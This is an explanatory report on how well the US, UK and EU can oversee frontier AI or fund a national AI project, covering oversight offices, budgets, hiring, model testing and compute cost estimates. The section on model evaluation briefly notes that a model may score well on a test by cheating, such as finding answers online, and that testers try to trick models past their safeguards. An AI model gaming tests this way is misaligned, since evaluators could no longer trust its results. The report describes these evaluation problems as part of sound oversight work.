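# Government capacity for large AI interventions: project costs, technical staff and the speed of hiring

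## What government capacity means, and which bodies oversee frontier AI

Government capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It matters in AI policy because many current proposals are large. Some people want the state to fund a national programme to build advanced AI, and others want officials to test every frontier model before release. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public office that tests or regulates frontier AI. All three offices date from 2023 or 2024, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

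### State capacity

Political scientists and economists usually use the term state capacity for a state's ability to achieve its goals, such as collecting taxes, enforcing contracts or running schools. In an influential account, *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann illustrated the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on the spot but has trouble with people once they are out of her sight. A modern democracy lacks that despotic power but has the infrastructural power to tax incomes at source almost anywhere in its territory.

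The two kinds of power vary independently. The Soviet Union tended to have both, while today's capitalist democracies are, in Mann's terms, "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". Mann added that these democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. A frontier AI company is closer to a dominant group than to an ordinary taxpayer, so a government's general efficiency is a poor guide to what it can do about AI.

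*State Infrastructural Power*, an article on how to define and measure Mann's concept, distinguishes three ways later scholars have read it: as the capabilities of the central state, its reach across its territory, and its effects on society. For frontier AI, the state's capabilities matter most, because the companies are few and easy to find, but it is hard to know what their models can do and to act on that knowledge.

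Economists came to the subject later, because their models had mostly taken an effective state for granted. Besley and Persson (2009), in *The origins of state capacity*, dropped that assumption and treated capacity as something a government has to buy in advance. In their model a government chooses how well to protect property rights, p, and how heavily to tax, t, subject to two ceilings:

p ≤ π and t ≤ τ

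Here π is legal capacity (courts, judges, property registers) and τ is fiscal capacity (a tax administration and the means of checking that people pay). Both ceilings depend on earlier investment. To raise them between period 1 and period 2, the government pays L(π₂ − π₁) and F(τ₂ − τ₁) in period 1, before it knows how valuable public goods such as defence will be in period 2. The model makes the cost of legal capacity convex, so a large increase costs disproportionately more than a small one.

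Besley and Persson found that legal and fiscal capacity are typically complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on investing in the other. They also found that shared threats encourage governments to build both. Britain first introduced an income tax under the pressure of the Napoleonic Wars, and the United States introduced its own during the Civil War.

The comparison with AI is an analogy, since tax offices and courts differ greatly from a laboratory that tests AI models. But as in the model, what a government can do about AI this year depends on what it built in earlier years, when it could not know how much it would need. The model also assumes that capacity never wears out, which fits AI poorly because a team of AI specialists loses members to other employers and its methods age with each generation of AI models.

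### Money, people, time and authority

In AI policy, government capacity consists of money, people, time and authority. Money is what an office may lawfully spend in a given year, which can be far less than politicians have announced. People are the staff who can do the work, and an oversight body most needs engineers and scientists who can run experiments on a model and interpret the results.

Time here means the delay between a decision and a working result. It matters more in AI than in most fields because of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the institutions that govern it. Reorganisations add to the delay. In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department responsible for science and technology. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a consultant to the government who expected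 to get nothing done until September or October at the earliest.

Authority includes legal powers over companies and a say in the government's own decisions. Funding does not provide it. The main American oversight body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget on the British scale might not give CAISI the authority to do its job, because neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it.

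Capacity is also different from willingness, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though testing continued. An observer who saw no new reports might have concluded that CAISI could no longer produce them. That autumn, the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had the staff and wanted to test the models, but it lacked the capacity to do so because it had no legal means of obtaining them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

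Capacity also does not guarantee good policy. A capable government can carry out a bad plan efficiently, although even a sensible plan can fail for lack of a dozen engineers. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which showed that it had the authority to take leading models offline at short notice. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and Transformer judges that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision.

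Over time, willingness and capacity affect each other. A government with no interest in a problem will not pay for people who understand it, so a later government that takes the problem seriously has to build that expertise from nothing.

### Building AI and overseeing it

A government can intervene in AI on a large scale by building or buying AI itself, or by overseeing the companies that build it. The Genesis Mission, a US federal programme to apply AI to scientific research, is an example of the first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, joined it in August 2026 and is contributing through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The more ambitious proposals are for a national AI project, meaning a state-led programme to build advanced AI, with spending comparable, as a share of the economy, to the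 Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

A project of that size would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, roughly a thousand times as much as oversight, which costs tens or hundreds of millions. The two are therefore likely to run short of different things. For a national project, the first obstacle is the budget, and a state that finds the money can buy much of the rest from private contractors. An oversight body needs little money relative to any large country's budget, so if it runs short, that is usually because legislators or ministers gave it low priority. Its harder problems tend to be finding specialists, hiring them soon enough, and having the power to use what they learn.

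### The three oversight bodies

**CAISI** began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in October 2023 alongside an executive order on AI, according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change followed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes that order from inside NASA. CAISI is still the more familiar acronym.

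CAISI has no power to compel companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations focused on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In late 2026 it had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics in that article feared political interference with CAISI's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

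**AISI** started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The British government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). It later became the AI Security Institute. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when a government reorganisation moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Like CAISI, it depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. After the 17-day interruption, the British government said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

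**The AI Office** is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so it has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this may include access to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

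The start date for these enforcement powers was 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of their use. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the office had far too few resources for its mandate, with a small unit covering the riskiest models and even fewer outside evaluators available.

### How American budgets and hiring work

The US government normally needs two separate acts of Congress to spend money: an authorisation, which permits spending on a purpose, often up to a stated sum, and an appropriation, which provides the money. An office with a large authorisation and a small appropriation can spend only the amount appropriated.

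CAISI's appropriation in 2026 was $10 million, while one draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for it. Some House members tried to get closer to $100 million through a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Transformer reports that they ran into a procedural rule that caps such bills at an amount set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

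Authorising legislation can also give CAISI's duties a legal basis, which money cannot. Those duties are not currently written into statute, so an administration can change or ignore them fairly easily. The narrower bill would write them into law, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might also help CAISI to recruit.

Most federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service. The agency advertises the job, assesses applicants against set criteria, and ranks them or sorts them into quality groups, with a preference for military veterans. The manager then chooses from the top of the list. This procedure is meant to prevent patronage, and it does, but it slows hiring somewhat. It also works badly when the people who first screen applicants cannot tell a strong machine-learning researcher from a weak one.

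Jobs in the excepted service are not subject to this procedure. Congress, the president or the government's personnel office can exempt a type of job, and the agency can then use its own simpler process. Exemption does not raise the salary, which is often the bigger obstacle to hiring AI specialists. Britain similarly requires civil servants to be selected on merit through fair and open competition, with exceptions for urgent or specialist needs.

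### What testing a frontier model involves

The daily work of CAISI and AISI is model evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The British institute's founding document, AI Safety Institute (2023), states its aim as understanding "what each new model is capable of". Developers often cannot predict a new model's abilities, because they emerge in training without anyone programming them.

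An evaluation usually starts from a particular danger, such as a model breaking into a company's network. The testers turn the danger into tasks with checkable results, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. They give the model the tools it would have in real use, such as a command line and a web browser, and run each task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Then they compare its success rate with that of earlier models or human experts. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use it.

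AISI recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It found that the best recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives officials who are considering restricting a closed model a rough idea of how soon similar abilities would be freely available anyway.

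Other evaluations measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI model. Researchers can give the same difficult task to two groups, only one of which has the model, and compare how they do. Such studies are slow, and those on biological weapons need specialists in biology as well as in AI. The methods are still being developed, and CAISI published a first draft of guidance for public comment only in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Testers also examine safeguards by trying to persuade or trick a model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse.

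ABC News draws a comparison with car safety, where American regulators crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is partial because regulators can buy the cars they test, whereas an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers. An outside body can test the model before release only if the company cooperates or the law requires it to.

The results are also harder to interpret than those of a crash test. A model may score well by cheating, for example by finding the answer online, a problem CAISI discusses on its NIST research blog. A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time, and it takes an experienced tester to tell which.

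## What a national project to build advanced AI would cost

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, called for a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The proposal was the top one of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission gave no specific investment plan. Axios (2025) interviewed two of its members the following February and described a broad desire in both parties to out-compete China.

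Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor who had worked at an AI company, had already forecast something similar in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the companies could work for the government, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it, without being nationalised. As a precedent for this speed, he cited the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks in response to Covid.

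### What "cost" can mean

The price of such a project can mean what the country could afford, judging by its spending on great projects in the past. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project help estimate only this figure. The price can also mean the total cost of the chips, buildings, electricity and salaries the project would need. Or it can mean what taxpayers would pay, which might be much less than the full cost if the government used computers that companies had already bought.

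Nobody can estimate the project's needs with much confidence, because nobody knows how much computing AGI would take, so estimates usually extend past trends. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024) starts from an estimate that the cost of training a leading model grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. By late 2024 a top model cost nearly $200 million. On the same trend, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and almost $6 trillion in 2035, though Martens did not find the 2035 figure plausible. Data centres cost about ten times as much as one training run but can be used for several, and Martens put their cost at up to $500 billion by 2030. Staff were often the largest part of the training cost, ahead of chips, while electricity made up only 4 to 6 percent.

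### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as yardsticks

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares the two projects with the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo cost $98 billion over fourteen. Each took 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year. The energy programmes cost more in total, $118 billion, but over 35 years, and they never took more than 0.1 percent of GDP in a year. They also had a weaker reputation for success.

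Total spending can therefore make a long, modest programme look bigger than a crash programme. For a project meant to win a race, the annual peak matters more, because it limits how much equipment the project can buy at once. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes Manhattan and Apollo as taking about 0.4 percent of GDP annually, but the Congressional Research Service found that share only in the peak years.

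The method of updating old prices matters even more. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the entire inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion and that of Apollo at $250–300 billion. A peak year of spending at 0.4 percent of today's American economy would be about $122 billion, more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. The two measures differ so much because the US economy has grown far faster than prices since the 1940s. Headlines saying that AI has overtaken Manhattan and Apollo combined use inflation-adjusted totals, which are much easier to exceed.

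A larger figure for Apollo, 0.8 percent of GDP or about $244 billion a year today, covers all of NASA at its peak and may be somewhat high. The Congressional Research Service counted $4.5 billion for NASA in 1966, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 percent of GDP, NASA as a whole took about 0.6 percent, or a little over $180 billion a year today.

A good argument for measuring by share of GDP is that it shows how much of its resources a country gave up, and the United States has accepted a sacrifice of this size twice, once in peacetime. Measuring by share of federal spending gives lower numbers. The Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal outlays at its peak, because the wartime budget was so large, and Apollo took 2.2 percent. With federal spending now above $7 trillion a year, those shares would be about $70 billion and $155 billion.

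All these measures describe a willingness to pay and leave out what the work requires. Nobody set the Manhattan Project's budget as a share of the economy. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service, the War Department got what amounted to a blank cheque in 1944 from congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project. A programme that bought a large part of the world's AI chips could hardly be kept that secret.

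Both projects also had a clear end point and a single customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service argued that this made them poor models for energy research, which had several competing goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. AI resembles energy in these respects, because companies already sell it to hundreds of millions of people and experts would probably disagree about whether a given system counted as AGI.

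The method also works badly for smaller countries. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so 0.8 percent of it is about $30 billion a year, but a British project would have to buy its chips on the same world market.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Berg and Ho (2025) converted the historical shares into an amount of computing. They estimated how large a model the US government could train by the end of 2027 if it started a project that pooled private companies' AI resources and spent at the peak rate of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

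AI researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Taking the higher budget, Berg and Ho calculated:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The project spends $244 billion in each of three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing speed each year, so the second year's hardware budget buys 1.3 times as much as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much. Over the three years, the project buys 3.99 times as much computing speed as it does in the first year alone.

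The estimate starts from the price of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. The chip can perform 22 billion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for every dollar it costs, which implies a price of about $45,000 a chip. All the hardware together could in theory perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

The remaining factors convert that speed into an amount of computation. Training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large cluster are idle much of the time, waiting for data, so Berg and Ho counted only 40 percent of the theoretical speed. They doubled the result because they expected the project to train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but twice as fast to process.

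The result is nearly 6,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Without the assumed fall in chip prices, a dollar would buy no more computing in the third year than in the first, and the total would fall by only a quarter, to about 0.9 × 10²⁹. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of NASA's would halve the original total.

Berg and Ho also estimated how much computing the project would have if it took over most of the AI hardware in the United States. They valued the hardware already in the country at about $99 billion, based on Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI computing, and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion worth a year. Together this would equal about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they calculated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the 40 percent utilisation and 8-bit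 numbers of their other calculation, the same chips would perform closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote.

The second calculation counts only private money. Berg and Ho found that private buyers were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-scale project would. In their estimate, much of the project's advantage therefore comes from putting the chips under one organisation, which a government could in principle do without buying any.

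Berg and Ho estimated that the computing power of 27 million H100s would require 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They assumed that chips would become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. A power plant of more than 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. But the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and Berg and Ho estimated that enough new capacity would cost only about $8 billion. The president could speed up delivery by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

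### Would the money buy the chips?

Berg and Ho assumed that Congress would provide the money, and studied whether the project could get the physical resources it needed. They named a war over Taiwan as one way their calculation could fail. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A war there might persuade Congress to pay for a crash project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Political support for spending $244 billion a year would be harder to find in peacetime, when the chips would be available.

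Chip supply has become tight even without a war. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding limit on the construction of AI data centres, because new factories take years to build. The shortage extends to the parts around the processor. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that all three big memory makers had sold most of their 2026 output by April.

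If the government spent another $244 billion in the chip market, it would mostly raise prices or take chips from other buyers, at least for the first few years. It could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, but that would not produce more chips. Berg and Ho acknowledged that they had left out the effect of extra demand on prices.

Prices in 2026 are mixed evidence for their assumption that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. The Economist found that the rental price of an H100, a four-year-old chip, rose by about 30 percent in the five months to April because customers could not get newer ones. But new chips have continued to offer better value. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much computing per dollar, an average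 improvement of around 50 percent a year, though part of it comes from using less precise numbers.

The price also depends on who is buying. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google's TPU v6e chip provides about ten times as much computing per dollar as Berg and Ho assumed for the H100. This comparison overstates Google's advantage because it counts what Google pays its suppliers and omits the cost of servers. Still, a government buying from Nvidia would pay Nvidia's large profit margin, which Google avoids on the chips it designs itself.

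The electricity estimate seems low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, holding the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 30 gigawatts. If newer chips used half as much power for the same work, the total would still be around 15 gigawatts, twice Berg and Ho's figure. Their power assumptions include the 40 percent utilisation, which may explain part of the gap, because a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity.

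On the other hand, they were right that someone could supply 7.4 gigawatts to one place. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a Louisiana data centre with a planned capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, and American developers are preparing more than 250 gigawatts of new gas generation, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach). It is less certain when a single site could hold enough computing capacity. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee held the record, with a planned expansion to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Cottier expected nothing much larger before the second half of 2027. At the same pace, the record would take about two and a half years to grow from 1.4 million to 27 million. The project could avoid needing such a large site by training one model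 across several, but this is technically harder.

The last difficulty is that preparing for a very large training run takes time. Researchers first test their methods on smaller models, and because each round of tests depends on the results of the one before, more money can make the rounds bigger but can't make them all happen at once. Berg and Ho gave this as a reason for caution and cited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. According to the same article, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, used more training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

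Grok 4 is also the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, but it barely rose over the previous year, from about 4 × 10²⁶. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and Epoch AI labels some of its estimates "speculative", so there may have been larger runs. But Berg and Ho's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 400 times the known record, and their date is only a year away.

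Chip supply only partly explains the slow growth. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about utilisation and precision, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than 20 times the largest known run. But OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion users, and in 2024, the year for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, it used most of its research computing for experiments. A national project would also need to experiment, so it could not devote three years' worth of hardware to one final run without giving up the research that makes such a run worthwhile.

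### Private spending as a yardstick

Since 2025, private investment has grown so much that the Manhattan and Apollo figures no longer look large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected the biggest technology companies' plans for capital spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. The table compares these plans with the historical peaks, using the US GDP of about $30 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply.

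| Annual spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, at today's GDP | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak year, at today's GDP | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.5% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| The four companies together, 2026 | up to $740 billion | 2.4% |

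Each of the four companies plans to spend more in 2026 than the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. Berg and Ho's calculation uses a budget of three years at NASA's peak share, which would come to $732 billion, about what the four companies together plan to spend in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion on top of that.

The four companies' combined forecasts also grew during the year, from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, by Fitzgerald's count (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

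These sums are not directly comparable with the budget of a national project. They cover the whole world, and some of the money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud computing division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Much of the AI equipment runs existing products, and the four companies are rivals that each build their own. But even if only half of the $740 billion went to AI in the United States, it would exceed NASA's peak share by about 50 percent.

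So states are no longer the only ones that could pay for AI on this scale, if they ever were. Aschenbrenner did not quite argue that only a state could pay, and he predicted that big technology companies would each invest "many hundreds of billions" of dollars, in a passage that appears in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He wanted a government project mainly because he thought that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control a technology with such military power. High private spending does not weaken either argument, though someone who accepts both could conclude that the government should guard and supervise the companies and leave them to pay for the chips.

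A better financial argument for state funding is that private money could run out. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than they earned in cash from their operations. Partly because of worries about this spending, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October 2026. Investors eventually expect a return, whereas a government can pay for something that may never earn one, as the United States did with Apollo. Martens estimated in 2024 that productivity across the advanced economies would need to grow by about 3 percent a year to justify the rising cost of AI models up to 2030.

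But if AI becomes too expensive for the companies, the government may not be able to afford it for long either. The leading developers have been increasing their computing about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that their share cannot keep growing once they use nearly all the chips. After that, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would bring it to $4 trillion, or about 13 percent of today's US GDP. Neither the Manhattan Project nor the Apollo program is a precedent for spending on that scale, and Epoch AI thinks it would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

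### What taxpayers would pay for pooled computers

If companies are already buying the chips, the government's contribution might be to pool them. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give a project four to five times the computing power of the largest single effort, which would move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later figures suggest a slightly smaller gain. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, or 3.5 times what OpenAI used alone.

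Those five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI found that the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total, then around 20 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the world total has almost certainly passed the 27 million that Berg and Ho allotted to their project. But to gather that many, the government would have to take over computers that thousands of other businesses depend on.

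The companies would expect payment. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and a voluntary joint venture would have to offer terms that shareholders could accept. Rents give a rough idea of the price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had the equivalent of about a million H100s on average. At that rate, the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents would cost a little under $100 billion a year. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is up to $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the 6.1 million could cost as much as $300 billion a year.

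The range of $100–300 billion a year is close to the figures from the Manhattan and Apollo projects, although it was derived differently. It covers only the use of existing machines, not researchers' salaries or compensation for lost customers. Merging the companies' work could save money elsewhere, because they now keep their results secret and presumably repeat many of each other's experiments. A merged project would run each experiment once, but it would also lose the competition that pushes the companies to try different approaches.

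The government could pay much less if it took only a share of the companies' computing, or took it for only a few months. A 100-day run on all 6.1 million chips would cost about $25 billion to $80 billion in rent. A longer takeover would be harder to finance, because the companies order new chips expecting to sell the chips' output. If the government claimed most of that output, it would have to guarantee the companies a return on future orders or place the orders itself.

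## What governments have committed to large public AI programmes

No government has committed anything close to the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, has a headline figure of $5 billion, about eight days of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. The European Union's AI gigafactories have a headline figure of €30 billion, but the European Commission expects private investors to provide two-thirds of it. Governments have so far delivered a small part of either sum.

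### How an announcement becomes a computer

A public programme usually begins when a president or minister announces a sum. In the United States, Congress then authorises the spending and appropriates the money. An agency awards grants or signs contracts, and pays the recipients as they do the work. In a computing programme, someone also has to install the machine before researchers can use it.

Money can stall at any of these stages, even after Congress has appropriated it. In July 2026, members of a House committee asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in grants that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had held up (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

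The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, and the next one begins in 2028. Any money promised from it is only a proposal until the member states and the European Parliament agree on the budget. In Britain, a spending review sets each department's budget for several years, and Parliament approves the money annually. A new British government can easily drop a promise that no spending review has funded, as one did in 2024.

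| Programme | Headline sum | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | $5 billion from federal agencies | Several hundred million dollars awarded; no 2027 appropriation yet |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years | Full sum proposed in 2023; small pilot in use since 2024 |
| InvestAI (EU) | €200 billion, public and private | Investment target |
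| AI gigafactories (EU) | €30 billion, including €10 billion of public money | Bidding under way; no contracts |
| Public computing (UK) | £1 billion, plus up to £750 million for Edinburgh | Budgeted in 2025; one large earlier machine in use |
| Sovereign AI Unit (UK) | Up to £500 million | Budgeted in 2025 |
| "CERN for AI" | €30 billion to €100 billion | Proposal |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The mission does not aim to build AGI. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a platform that links supercomputers, datasets and AI models. The department also pays research teams to work on problems such as licensing nuclear plants faster and simulating the electricity grid.

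The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first. On 22 July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies, with no breakdown by agency or year. A few officials gave figures at a summit that day, which the American Institute of Physics reported in its newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The Department of Energy was contributing over $250 million. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet appropriated. NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across several years. If all of these count towards the $5 billion, they account for about $1.85 billion of it.

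Little of the $5 billion seems to be new. Kratsios told the House committee that it would come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. By spring 2026 the Department of Energy had already awarded $320 million for the mission's platform and invited applications for another $294 million. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, traces most of this money also to existing sources, namely the department's regular appropriations, including work that its Office of Science was already funding. Some came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that Congress passed four months before the mission began.

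In its 2027 budget, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which coordinates the Department of Energy's work on Genesis. But Congress had already appropriated that money for hydrogen projects under President Biden, according to Zhang (2026), *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. The same request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, with the deepest cut in biological and environmental research. All the programmes under the department's science chief would have received $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That total appears to include the $1.2 billion, so cuts elsewhere would have offset nearly all of the increase for AI and quantum computing.

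Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Relabelled money can still change what scientists do, because a laboratory that turns an existing grant towards AI may do quite different work. But the laboratory has to give up its earlier work, which was not clear from the $5 billion announcement.

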